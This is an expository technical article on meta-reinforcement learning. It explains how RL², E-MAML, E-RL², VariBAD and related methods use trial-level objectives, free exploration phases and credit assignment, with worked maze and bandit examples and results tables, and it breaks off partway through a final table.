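# How the training objective shapes exploration in meta-reinforcement learning

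## Tasks, episodes, trials and objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from its own experience which actions earn reward. Agents usually learn one task at a time and need a great deal of practice. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) reports that an agent needed nearly 40 days of nonstop play to learn one Atari video game, while a human player needed two hours. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) aims to narrow this gap by training an agent on many related tasks, so that it can learn a new one within a few attempts.

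*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates meta-reinforcement learning with a robot cook. The robot practises in many kitchens before it is sold, so in a customer's kitchen it only has to learn where the pots and spices are. Meta-reinforcement learning needs more training data in total than ordinary reinforcement learning, so it makes most sense where an agent will often meet new tasks.

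The designer of such a robot has to choose which rewards count in training. The designer might give the robot an evening to open cupboards before scoring its cooking, or might score its cooking from the first dinner. Beck and colleagues observe that agents learn to explore differently under these two objectives.

### Policy, reward and return

The usual formal model of a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another (the dynamics), a rule for rewards, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for how likely it is to take each action in each state.

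Duan and colleagues used a maze that will serve as an example here. The agent sees the maze from the inside and has to find a target. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the target, −0.04 for every step and −0.001 for hitting a wall. The return is the sum of such rewards over a stated span, often with a discount on later ones. For an episode of $H$ steps,

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

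where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 1$ every reward counts in full. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 percent of its size. Without discounting, an agent that reaches the target in 20 steps and touches no wall has a return of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and one that takes 50 steps has a return of −1. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return in an episode, meaning the highest average over everything that chance decides.

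### Tasks, trials and two speeds of learning

A task is one environment with fixed dynamics and rewards. In the maze example, a task is one layout with the target in one place. A task distribution gives the probability of each task, and the agent does not know at the start which task it faces. Duan and colleagues drew their training tasks from 1,000 random mazes and tested the agent on 1,000 others. Tasks in one distribution normally have the same states and actions but differ in their dynamics or rewards. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a racing track that is more slippery on some days than on others.

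An episode is one run in a task, from a start state to termination or a time limit (250 steps in the small mazes). A trial is a series of episodes in the same task. Between episodes, the maze stays the same and the agent returns to a start position but keeps its memory. When the trial ends, the agent's memory resets and it gets a new maze. The trial return is the return summed over all the trial's episodes. For an agent with two episodes in each maze, Duan and colleagues describe the best strategy as searching efficiently for the target in the first, then taking the best route to it in the second.

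Learning therefore happens at two speeds. Meta-training slowly adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network over many trials, while adaptation is the fast change of behaviour within one trial. Surveys also call these the outer loop and the inner loop. In some systems, the weights stay fixed during a trial and only the network's memory changes. Others take a few gradient steps, which are small corrections to the weights computed from the agent's experience in the new task.

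### Exploration and exploitation

An agent explores when it acts to gather information and exploits when it uses existing information to earn reward. Researchers disagree about the exact meaning of "exploration", so this is a working definition. One action can do both, for example when the path to an unvisited part of the maze also leads towards the target.

An agent that has completely learned a maze has nothing left to find out, and *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis et al., 2019) notes that the best policy for a known task takes no exploratory actions. Suppose instead that one side corridor is still unknown. Looking into it takes ten steps, which reduces the reward by 0.4. Half the time, it reveals a shortcut that comes too late for this episode but would save fifteen steps, or 0.6 of reward, in every later one. A score for the current episode alone counts the lost reward but none of the benefit.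 If the score also counts one later episode, the expected gain is 0.3, still less than the 0.4 lost. With two later episodes, the expected gain is 0.6, so the detour is worthwhile.

An objective that scores a single episode can still reward exploration within that episode. For example, an agent that does not know where the target is must search for it. However, the objective does not reward gathering information that is useful only in later episodes.

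Ordinary reinforcement learning also involves exploration, but at a different level. During training, the algorithm makes the agent try actions that do not currently look best, often at random, so that the policy can improve. In meta-RL this still happens in the outer loop, where Beck and colleagues call it meta-exploration, a search among ways of exploring. Exploration without the prefix happens inside a trial, and meta-training can fit it to the task distribution. For example, the robot cook can learn to open every cabinet on arrival, which is much more useful than moving at random.

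### The unknown task as hidden state

The standard way to describe the best possible behaviour in an unknown task is to treat the task's identity (here, the maze layout and target position) as a part of the state that the agent cannot see. A whole trial then becomes one long episode of a partially observable problem in which the hidden part never changes. Duan and colleagues trace the idea to Feldbaum's 1960 dual control theory, in which a controller steers a system and its own estimate of that system together.

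Since the agent cannot see the task, it has to act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each task consistent with its experience. Zintgraf and colleagues show this in a small grid with a goal in an unknown cell. At first, every candidate cell is equally likely. Each time the agent enters a candidate cell and finds it empty, that cell's probability drops to zero and the others rise. The best strategy is to search the candidates without revisiting cells. After finding the goal, the agent can go straight to it in the next episode.

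The formal version is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which the state $s_t$ and the belief $b_t$ together form an enlarged state. The agent's objective is

$$J^+(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H^+-1} \gamma^t R^+(s_t, b_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $R^+$ is the average reward for action $a_t$ over the tasks still possible, weighted by the belief. The horizon $H^+$ is the number of steps included in the sum, which may be one episode of $H$ steps or $N$ episodes, so that $H^+ = N \times H$. A policy that maximises this sum is Bayes-optimal. As Zintgraf and colleagues write, it reduces uncertainty "only insofar as it helps to maximise the expected return within the horizon".

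*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines the value of information in this framework as the reward the best agent can expect from a state with the information it has gathered, minus the reward it could expect from the same state with only its initial beliefs. Searching an empty section of a maze has positive value because it narrows down where the reward can be. A television that flips channels at random may supply endless new observations, but their value is zero if none of them helps the agent get more reward.

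Lidayan and colleagues' main example is a caterpillar on a weed. It can eat there for a guaranteed reward of 21, or lose 5 by crawling to a nearby bush that has better food one time in ten. If the bush is empty, it can crawl back and stay on the weed. The Bayes-optimal policy plans for this possible return, so it takes into account what the caterpillar will learn. The trip is worth making if the discount factor is close enough to 1. If the discount factor is low, later rewards count for too little to justify the delay and the caterpillar never checks the bush, so even optimal exploration can leave the better food undiscovered. Lidayan and colleagues point out that many common algorithms choose actions as if beliefs would never change, and so undervalue information.

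A Bayes-optimal policy can be computed exactly only for the smallest tasks, so meta-RL trains a network to approximate one. The agent's history of observations, actions and rewards in a trial is enough to compute the belief, so a network with memory can in principle learn to act as if it held that belief, given enough practice on sampled tasks. Some systems also train the network to represent the belief explicitly. Recent work such as *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the enlarged state and the horizon of $N \times H$ steps.

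### What the designer decides

A designer has to settle which episodes of the trial enter the score. Beck and colleagues cover the options with one expression. If a trial has $N$ episodes and the first $K$ do not count, meta-training maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{h=K+1}^{N} G_h$$

where $G_h$ is the return of episode $h$. With $K = 0$ the whole trial counts. With $K = N - 1$ only the last episode does, as in the set-up of *Simple Embodied Language Learning as a Byproduct of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where a few exploration episodes precede a single evaluation episode. The uncounted part is the free exploration phase. The agent may observe rewards there, but they add nothing to the training objective. In the survey's terms, "few-shot" meta-RL gives the agent a few such free episodes and "zero-shot" meta-RL scores it from the first step. (Beck and colleagues also use "few-shot"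 more loosely, for any setting in which adaptation takes only a handful of episodes.) Exploration need not stop when scoring begins: if many scored episodes remain, it can still pay to give up some reward early on.

It also matters how far back the training algorithm assigns credit for a reward, meaning which earlier actions it makes more likely. If the objective includes every episode's return but credit stops at the end of each episode, a search in the first episode gets no credit for the short route in the second. To assign that credit, the algorithm has to treat the trial as one continuous sequence. Even then, discounting can weaken the link. Duan and colleagues trained their maze agent with a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces a reward 250 steps later, the length of a full episode, to about 8 percent of its value. In the expression above, the discount restarts with each episode,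 so a reward is not discounted further for coming in a later episode.

An agent can explore and exploit with one policy or with two. A single policy has to use its memory to learn when to explore and when to exploit. With two, an exploration policy gathers information and an exploitation policy uses it to earn reward, and each can have its own objective. In *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023), for instance, the exploitation policy maximises the return of its own episode, while the exploration policy gathers information for it, regardless of its own return. A free exploration phase does not require two policies, since the same one can act in both parts of the trial.

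The remaining decision is whether the agent also receives rewards as input. In meta-RL, the outer process uses reward as a score to adjust the weights. The agent can also receive reward during the trial as an observation, alongside the state and its last action. An agent that does not know where the target is can learn a lot from the +1 it receives there. Duan and colleagues therefore supplied past rewards to their network, and ten years later *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) does the same with the previous reward. After meta-training, the weights no longer change, so the score has no further effect, but the agent still uses the rewards it observes to tell which task it is in.

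Reward can have either role without the other. In a free exploration phase, the agent can receive reward as an input even though it doesn't count toward the score. Beck and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which a company trains a robot in laboratory kitchens fitted with sensors for scratches and water damage. The sensors provide the training score, but customers' kitchens have none, so the robot can't use reward as an input and must rely on other observations that correlate with it.

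The score can even differ from the rewards that the agent observes. Lidayan and colleagues trained a network on a ten-pull game with two slot-machine arms, one paying with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The network always observed the true payouts, but in one version they added a bonus to the score for each pull of the arm that had paid first. The network then learned to stay with that arm too persistently, even when it was the worse arm and had paid by luck.

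### Base objective and mesa-objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a base objective from a mesa-objective. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. The training process is the base optimiser, and the quantity it optimises is the base objective. In reinforcement learning this is generally expected return, and in meta-RL it is the expected score the designer chose. If the trained model is itself an optimiser, it is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it pursues is its mesa-objective ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta"). Programmers do not specify the mesa-objective. Training arrives at it because it produced good results on the training tasks, and it can differ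 from the base objective. For example, if every door in training is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors may end up pursuing red things. A trained model need not have a mesa-objective, and good performance does not show that it has one, because whether a system is an optimiser depends on how it works inside.

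## RL² and return summed over the whole trial

In RL², Duan and colleagues counted every reward in the trial towards the training score. They gave the agent a memory that lasts for the whole trial but no rule for when to explore. Whether the agent searches carefully in the first episode depends on whether an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, during training, finds that doing so leads to enough reward later. The name refers to one reinforcement learning algorithm training another.

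### The network, its memory and its score

At every step, the network receives the current observation, its last action, the reward that followed and a termination flag, which is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. Because the network is recurrent, it also receives its hidden state from the previous step, a list of numbers (256 in these experiments) that serves as its memory. It computes a new hidden state from these inputs, then uses that state to compute a probability for each action.

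When the agent finds the target in a maze, the flag changes to 1, but the hidden state carries over into the next episode and can still hold the route. The hidden state resets only between trials. Duan and colleagues tried clearing part of it after every episode but found no improvement.

Because the weights stay fixed during a trial, everything the agent learns about the maze has to be stored in the hidden state. The weights determine how each observation or reward changes the hidden state, and how the hidden state affects the agent's behaviour. In effect, the weights encode a learning algorithm, and meta-training adjusts them to improve it.

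The score is the expected discounted reward over a trial of $T$ steps:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and the step count $t$ runs on from one episode to the next. Duan and colleagues note that maximising this score is equivalent to minimising cumulative pseudo-regret, a standard measure for bandit problems. A bandit is a game with several slot-machine arms, each with its own unknown payout. Pseudo-regret is the expected reward that the agent gives up by not always pulling the best arm:

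$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t}\right)$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average payout of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm the agent chose at pull $t$. The first term depends only on the task, so the agent can reduce its regret only by earning more. (With a discount, the equivalence holds if the regret carries the same discount.) Regret starts to build up at the first pull. The agent pays for each exploratory pull of a worse arm, but if it explores too little to find the best arm, it pays on every later pull as well.

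Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, proposed almost the same method in the same month. They too trained a recurrent network on summed reward, gave it its last action and reward as inputs, and reset its memory for each new task. When they removed the reward input, performance fell to chance on every bandit they tried this on. They thought the two projects differed mainly in their choice of tasks. Duan and colleagues mostly used tasks with little structure, such as bandits with independent arms, while Wang and colleagues wanted tasks with regularities that a learned strategy could exploit. One of their games shows especially clearly how an agent can learn to give up immediate reward for information.

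### How an early loss can earn credit

In this game, one of ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. An eleventh arm pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount reveals which arm pays 5. For example, a payout of 0.2 means arm 2. The agent has five pulls in each trial, and the arm that pays 5 changes from trial to trial. In Duan and colleagues' terms, each pull is an episode of one step.

The eleventh arm is the worst choice for a single pull because it pays 0.55 on average, while a random pick among the other ten averages 1.4. But an agent that pulls the eleventh arm first can collect 5 on each of the four remaining pulls, for an average total of 20.55. An agent that tries the ten arms one by one until it finds the 5 averages only 11.

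After training, Wang and colleagues' agent pulled the eleventh arm once and then went straight to the arm that paid 5. Wang and colleagues compared it with Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method that draws a plausible payout for each arm from its current belief and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Even with the correct starting beliefs, Thompson sampling searched through the other ten arms and skipped the eleventh, because that arm never pays more than the others.

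The training algorithm that produces such behaviour is a policy-gradient method. After a batch of trials, it changes the weights in the direction

$$\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\left(\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-t}r_k-b(h_t)\right)$$

The first factor is the change in the weights that would make action $a_t$ more likely when the hidden state is $h_t$. The bracket determines the size and sign of that change. It is the total reward from that step to the end of the trial, minus a baseline $b$, which is a prediction of that total made before the action. An action becomes more likely if the reward that follows is higher than predicted, and less likely if it is lower.

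Suppose the agent usually searches the ten arms, so that the baseline at the start of a trial is about 11. In one trial, it pulls the eleventh arm first and then uses the information it gains. Without discounting, the bracket for the first pull is on average 20.55 − 11 = 9.55, and the update makes that pull more likely. If the inner sum stopped at the end of each pull, the same action would earn 0.55 against a prediction of about 1.4, and the update would make it less likely. Wang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.8 in this game, which reduces 20.55 to about 12.4 and 11 to about 6.8, so the total for pulling the eleventh arm first is still higher.

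This credit depends on what the agent does next. If it pulls the eleventh arm, ignores the payout and then searches the other ten, it averages 8.55, which is less than 11, so at this stage the update discourages a pull that the best strategy needs. Training gets past this point only if the agent sometimes makes the pull and uses the payout in the same trial. Wang and colleagues kept the agent's choices varied early in training with a bonus for randomness that they gradually reduced to zero.

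The baseline also affects how the algorithm credits early actions. In RL², the baseline is a recurrent network, so its prediction can rise as soon as the agent learns something useful. In the game above, a good baseline's prediction would jump to 20 once the eleventh arm had paid out, before the agent had collected any of that reward. The algorithm can credit the first pull with this jump without waiting for the later rewards. A setting called λ controls how much the algorithm relies on such predictions. At 1 it uses the actual later rewards, and at 0 it uses only the next reward and the next prediction. Duan and colleagues used 0.3 for bandits and small random tasks and 0.99 for mazes. At 0.3, the algorithm properly credits a pull that gathers information only if the baseline can predict the remaining reward from the history.

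### Results in short and long trials

Duan and colleagues first tested RL² on bandits with 5, 10 or 50 arms. Each arm pays 1 with its own fixed probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and otherwise pays nothing. They compared RL² with Thompson sampling, the Gittins index, UCB1 and a greedy rule that always pulls the arm with the best record so far. The Gittins index scores each arm on its record and the value of learning more about it. Always pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal in an endless game with discounting, though they had to approximate the index. UCB1 adds a bonus to each arm's average payout, and the bonus shrinks as the agent pulls that arm more often. The researchers tuned the competing methods separately for each setting and gave the Bayesian ones the true distribution of payouts.

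The table shows total reward, averaged over 1,000 bandits.

| Pulls | Arms | Gittins index | UCB1 | Thompson sampling | Greedy | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 78.3 | 78.0 | 74.7 | 74.8 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 64.5 | 78.0 | 84.9 |
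| 500 | 5 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 402.0 | 380.6 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 10 | 437.8 | 437.1 | 429.5 | 395.0 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 463.7 | 457.6 | 427.2 | 402.8 | 438.9 |

With ten pulls, RL² matched or slightly beat every other method, but the differences were small, and even the greedy rule came within 0.3 of its return. At 100 pulls, RL² was still level with the Gittins index. With five arms, the best arm pays about 0.83 on average, so a player who knew which arm was best from the start would expect to earn about 83.3 in 100 pulls. RL² earned 78.7, a regret of about 4.6. It fell clearly short with 50 arms and 500 pulls, where it earned almost 25 less than the Gittins index.

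A bandit has no states to move between, so Duan and colleagues also generated random tasks with ten states and five actions, in which each action leads to a random next state and a noisy reward. An episode lasts ten steps. The strongest competitors were an algorithm that adds a bonus for rarely tried actions and an optimistic form of posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to whole tasks. The greedy planner here acts on its best current estimate of the task.

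| Episodes per trial | RL² | Best competitor | Greedy planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 156.2 | 150.2 (exploration bonus) | 134.8 |
| 25 | 445.7 | 427.8 (exploration bonus) | 368.8 |
| 50 | 936.1 | 930.7 (optimistic posterior sampling) | 769.3 |
| 75 | 1428.8 | 1449.2 (optimistic posterior sampling) | 1172.9 |
| 100 | 1913.7 | 1973.9 (optimistic posterior sampling) | 1578.5 |

RL² led by 4 percent in trials of ten episodes and trailed by 3 percent in trials of 100. Duan and colleagues think it led in the short trials because it began exploiting sooner. Ten episodes give the agent 100 steps in a task with 50 state-action pairs, or about two tries for each. That is too few to estimate the whole task, so it makes sense to settle early for actions that bring a reasonably high reward. A network trained on the return of trials of this length can learn when to settle, while the competing algorithms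 are mostly designed to perform well in the long run.

This is plausible, but Duan and colleagues report only total rewards for these tasks, not when each agent stopped exploring. Less exploration alone doesn't explain the lead, because the greedy planner did much worse than the algorithm with an exploration bonus, even in the shortest trials. RL² may also benefit from being able to change course at every step, while the greedy planner and plain posterior sampling update their plan only once per episode.

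### Why long trials were harder

The shortfall in long trials could have come from the network, if 256 numbers were not enough memory for a good strategy, or from the algorithm that trained it. To test this, Duan and colleagues trained the same network architecture to imitate recorded games played using the Gittins index, on the bandit with 50 arms and 500 pulls. On new bandits, this network did as well as the Gittins index. The architecture could therefore represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had not produced it. Duan and colleagues concluded that the outer-loop algorithm was the immediate bottleneck.

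The imitation test rules out the network as what limited performance on that bandit. It does not quite isolate the training algorithm as the cause, because it also replaced the objective. RL² used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 500 pulls away counts for less than 1 percent of its size, but the scores in the tables are undiscounted totals. Even a perfect optimiser would therefore have undervalued exploration that pays off late in a 500-pull trial. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains, since nobody reports the same test with a higher discount factor.

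The problem persisted with a newer network and training algorithm. *RL³* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2025) rebuilt RL² with a transformer, which can look back at its whole history directly, and a more recent policy-gradient algorithm. It then tested this version on Duan and colleagues' random tasks with trials of various lengths. Beyond 500 steps, the rebuilt RL² earned a shrinking share of what an agent with full knowledge of the task would get.

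Bhatia and colleagues then gave the agent more than the raw history. They added estimates of each action's value, which a conventional algorithm computed from the agent's experience in the current task, and counts of how often the agent had tried each action. With the same objective, agents given this extra input kept improving as trials grew longer and needed fewer training rounds. One reason they give is that learning to predict future reward gets harder as the history grows. This fits the role of the baseline in RL², where a poor prediction late in the trial also distorts the credit for early actions.

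Najar and colleagues address the same difficulty by dividing the agent's memory. In METTA, the detailed memory resets every episode, but the agent keeps one short summary of each earlier episode to consult later. In mazes that give reward only at the goal, their agent visited new areas from one episode to the next and repeated fewer of its old paths.

### Mazes and forgotten targets

The maze experiments came closest to a realistic exploration problem, because the agent saw only images from inside the maze. Duan and colleagues trained it on small mazes with two episodes per trial. Successful runs took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. With a penalty of 0.04 per step, that difference adds about 0.53 to the reward. The agent reached the target in more than 99 percent of small mazes in each episode, so the gain came from shorter routes.

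Duan and colleagues also tested the agent on larger mazes and in trials of up to five episodes, neither of which it had seen in training. In the larger mazes, the average number of steps fell from 180.1 in the first episode to 151.8 in the second. In the small mazes, the third to fifth episodes each took about 43 steps, so the agent kept most of its gain but did not improve further.

Despite these averages, the second run was longer than the first in 8.3 percent of small mazes and 28.6 percent of large ones. Duan and colleagues show cases in which the agent found the target, then seemed to forget where it was and searched again in the second episode. Under the trial-return objective this is a mistake, because the second search lowers the return and gives the agent no new information. The figures come from the best of several training runs, and results varied greatly with the random starting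 weights.

Wang and colleagues saw similar variation on a task where the agent had to learn from one try which of two unfamiliar pictures was rewarded. With the best settings, 43 percent of runs of their stronger network reached the highest possible performance. The other runs had the same objective and kind of tasks but did not fully learn the strategy. RL² also did poorly on the grid benchmark Krazy World and on tasks where exploring lowers reward at first.

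Hoppmann and Scholz report similarly mixed results from later research. They cite experiments in which RL² matched the Bayes-optimal strategy on bandits simple enough to solve exactly. They also report that on simulated walking robots and robot arms, it improved slightly at the start of a trial and then hardly at all.

### What makes the agent explore

In RL², the agent faces the same task for several episodes in a row and remembers the earlier ones, and training credits an action with reward from later episodes. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, removed each of these features in turn to see which ones exploration depends on.

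They call their objective greedy because it contains no bonus for exploring. In their main runs, however, it is a discounted return over the whole trial. A reward one episode later counts for 90 percent of its size and a reward ten episodes later for about 35 percent, so the agent still gets credit for gathering information that helps later. The objective is greedy in the ordinary sense only in the runs where they set the discount factor between episodes to zero.

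Rentschler and Roberts used the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, a pretrained language model, as their agent. It takes recent actions, observations and rewards as input, in the form of text-like tokens. They trained it to estimate the value of each action, and it then takes the action with the highest estimate. All its training data came from random actions. After each episode, the task changed with probability $1/n$, so the number of episodes per trial was random, with an average of $n$.

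The experiments used a three-armed bandit and a gridworld called Frozen Lake, where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. Reaching the goal in $t$ steps gives a reward of $1/t$. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the average for random actions and 1 is the average for an agent with full knowledge of the task.

| Mean episodes per trial | Thompson sampling, bandit | Trained agent, bandit | Trained agent, gridworld |
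|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

Rentschler and Roberts reasonably conclude that exploration needs a recurring task, but the lowest row of the bandit results adds little support for this. When a trial is a single pull and nothing distinguishes the arms beforehand, no strategy can do better than chance. The scores measure the reward the agent earned, and with one pull the agent has no later pull in which to use what it learned.

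The effect of memory is easier to interpret. In the bandit, the agent scored 0.704 when it could look back over 1,024 tokens, 0.547 with 64 and −0.052 with 32. In the gridworld, where episodes take up more tokens, the score had already fallen from 0.670 to 0.120 at 256 tokens. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which memory also helped. A navigation agent with a recurrent memory took about 100 steps to first find a hidden goal in a trial and about 30 steps on later visits, while a network without memory got no faster.

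Rentschler and Roberts expected exploration to disappear when they set the episode discount to zero, so that training gave no credit for reward in later episodes. In the bandit, however, the agent's performance did not drop appreciably. In the gridworld, the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, still well above random.

### Exploration without credit

Rentschler and Roberts explain the bandit result by what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. With no credit for later pulls, the agent's estimate for an arm should be the arm's expected payout on the next pull. But a transformer's output varies with irrelevant details of a long history, so they propose that its estimates behave like random draws from a range of plausible payouts. Picking the highest draw would then resemble Thompson sampling, which explores without planning ahead. As evidence, they placed different random episodes in the agent's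 memory before each run on the same bandit. The agent's first choices varied widely across runs, and its choices became more uniform as it gained experience. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof of this mechanism.

The first choices could also vary because all arms look equally good at the start and a network picks one through some accident in its history, without representing its uncertainty. The choices would still agree once the evidence favours one arm.

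An agent can also try several arms without random draws. In Duan and colleagues' bandits, the greedy rule starts with an estimate of one half for every arm. If the first arm gives no reward, its estimate drops to a third and the rule moves on to an untried arm because that arm now looks better. The rule therefore gathers information even though it places no value on doing so. With five arms and 100 pulls, it earned 74.8 and Thompson sampling earned 74.7. The rule does worse in longer trials because it can settle on an arm that gives a reward slightly more than half the time and never try the rest. With five arms and 500 pulls, it earned over 20 less than Thompson sampling.

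Rentschler and Roberts' trials had three arms and averaged 30 pulls, a range where a greedy rule can do well. They compared their agent with Thompson sampling and with a rule that sometimes chooses at random, but not with a purely greedy rule. Their agent may therefore have learned to estimate payouts well without exploring in any stronger sense.

The gridworld score of 0.408 is also easy to explain, because an objective that scores only the current episode still rewards the search for the goal. Once the agent has found the goal, it can remember it and return in the next episode. The higher score with long-term credit suggests that the agent also benefited from detours, or something like them, that help only in later episodes.

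Exploration can therefore appear even when the objective does not reward it, as a by-product of seeking immediate reward or of randomness in the agent's choices. The evidence does not cover actions that give up immediate reward to gain information. Pulling Wang and colleagues' eleventh arm is such an action. Neither a greedy rule nor Thompson sampling would choose it, but an agent trained on the reward from all five pulls did. Training an agent on the same game with only the current pull's reward would test Rentschler and Roberts' claim more directly than their bandit does, because in their bandit any arm worth learning about may also be worth pulling for its immediate reward.

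### Changing the learner and keeping the objective

VariBAD and HyperX still maximise return over the whole trial but try to make this easier to learn. In VariBAD, Zintgraf and colleagues train a separate part of the network to summarise the agent's experience as a belief about the task, by having it predict past and future rewards and states. The policy then takes this belief as input. Without the prediction training, the method reduces to RL². In their grid with the hidden goal, VariBAD performed as well from the third episode on as an agent that knew the goal's position. The exact Bayes-optimal strategy reached that level one episode earlier.

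HyperX builds on VariBAD for tasks where reward is so rare that training may never find a good way to explore. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a treasure hidden in tall grass next to a mountain. Climbing the mountain to look for the treasure earns more over many tasks than combing the grass, but earlier methods often failed to learn this. HyperX adds one bonus for new combinations of state and belief, and another for experiences that the belief network predicts badly. Both bonuses fade during training, so that the finished agent aims only at the task's reward.

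## E-MAML, E-RL² and reward counted only after free exploration

When every reward in the trial counts, early exploration lowers the agent's score unless later rewards make up for it. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (*Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, 2018) argued that meta-training need not penalize the agent for this exploration, because if the aim is good performance after adaptation, the early episodes only have to supply useful data. They applied this to two algorithms, MAML and RL², and named the new versions E-MAML and E-RL², with E for exploration.

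The shared letter hides a difference. E-RL² changes which rewards count. E-MAML keeps MAML's score and changes which actions get credit for it.

### From MAML to E-MAML

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, adapts by changing the network's weights. In a new task, the agent collects some episodes with its starting weights, then takes one or a few policy-gradient steps, which make the better-rewarded actions more likely. Meta-training scores the updated policy and adjusts the starting weights to raise that score. The episodes before the update are already a free exploration phase, because their rewards determine the gradient step but normally add nothing to the score.

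Let $\theta$ be the starting weights, $\bar\tau$ the episodes before the update and $\tau$ an episode after it. The update $U(\theta,\bar\tau)$ gives the new weights, and $\pi_\theta(\bar\tau)$ is the probability of collecting $\bar\tau$ with the starting weights. The expected return after the update is

$$J(\theta)=\int\pi_\theta(\bar\tau)\left(\int\pi_{U(\theta,\bar\tau)}(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,d\tau\right)d\bar\tau$$

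The double integral averages over everything that can happen before the update and everything that can happen after it. The starting weights affect this average in two ways: they are the point from which the gradient step sets out, and they determine which early episodes the agent is likely to collect. By the product rule, the derivative has one term for each:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\iint R(\tau)\Big[\pi_\theta(\bar\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_{U(\theta,\bar\tau)}(\tau)+\pi_{U(\theta,\bar\tau)}(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(\bar\tau)\Big]d\bar\tau\,d\tau$$

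Nobody can sum over all possible episodes, but the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$ turns both terms into averages that an algorithm can estimate from $M$ sampled pairs of early and late episodes:

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}R(\tau^i)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{U(\theta,\bar\tau^i)}(\tau^i)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\bar\tau^i)\Big]$$

The first term is MAML as originally implemented. It treats the early episodes as fixed and adjusts the starting weights so that a gradient step on those episodes produces a better policy. If the starting policy always goes left, this term can only improve how the agent uses what it finds there.

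E-MAML adds the second term, which makes early actions more likely when the return after the update is high. The term is multiplied by this later return, $R(\tau)$, and does not include the early episode's own return, $R(\bar\tau)$. If an agent does better after the update when it has gone right in the early episode, it will go right more often, even if going right earned less at the time.

Early reward still matters in E-MAML because the gradient step weights each early episode by its reward. In the simplest version, an episode with no reward leaves the weights unchanged. Suppose a robot reads a floor plan on the wall but earns no reward for it. RL² can store the plan in its hidden state, but a plain policy-gradient step cannot use it. E-MAML therefore explores mostly by searching for places where reward reveals the task.

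### E-RL² and the masked reward

RL² needs no extra term of this kind, because it treats the trial as one sequence and already credits early actions with later reward. For E-RL², Stadie and colleagues instead changed the score. They designated some episodes of each trial as exploration episodes. During these, the network receives its rewards as input, as usual. When the training algorithm computes returns, it replaces those rewards with zero:

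$$R(x_i)=\sum_{j=i}^{T}\gamma^j\,r_j\,\chi(x_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is the network's input at step $i$, and $\chi$ is 0 in an exploration episode and 1 in any other. Stadie and colleagues call this a "less principled" extension, inspired by E-MAML but not derived in the same way.

The maze with the unknown side corridor shows the effect of the mask. In this example, a trial has two episodes, E-RL² masks the reward from the first, and there is no discounting. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.04. The known route takes 20 steps, for a return of 0.2. Exploring the corridor adds ten steps to the first episode, which lowers its return to −0.2. Half the time, the agent finds a shortcut and finishes the second episode in five steps, for a return of 0.8. Otherwise it takes the known route again, so the second episode's return averages 0.5.

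| What the agent does | First episode | Second episode | Score in RL² | Score in E-RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the known route twice | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
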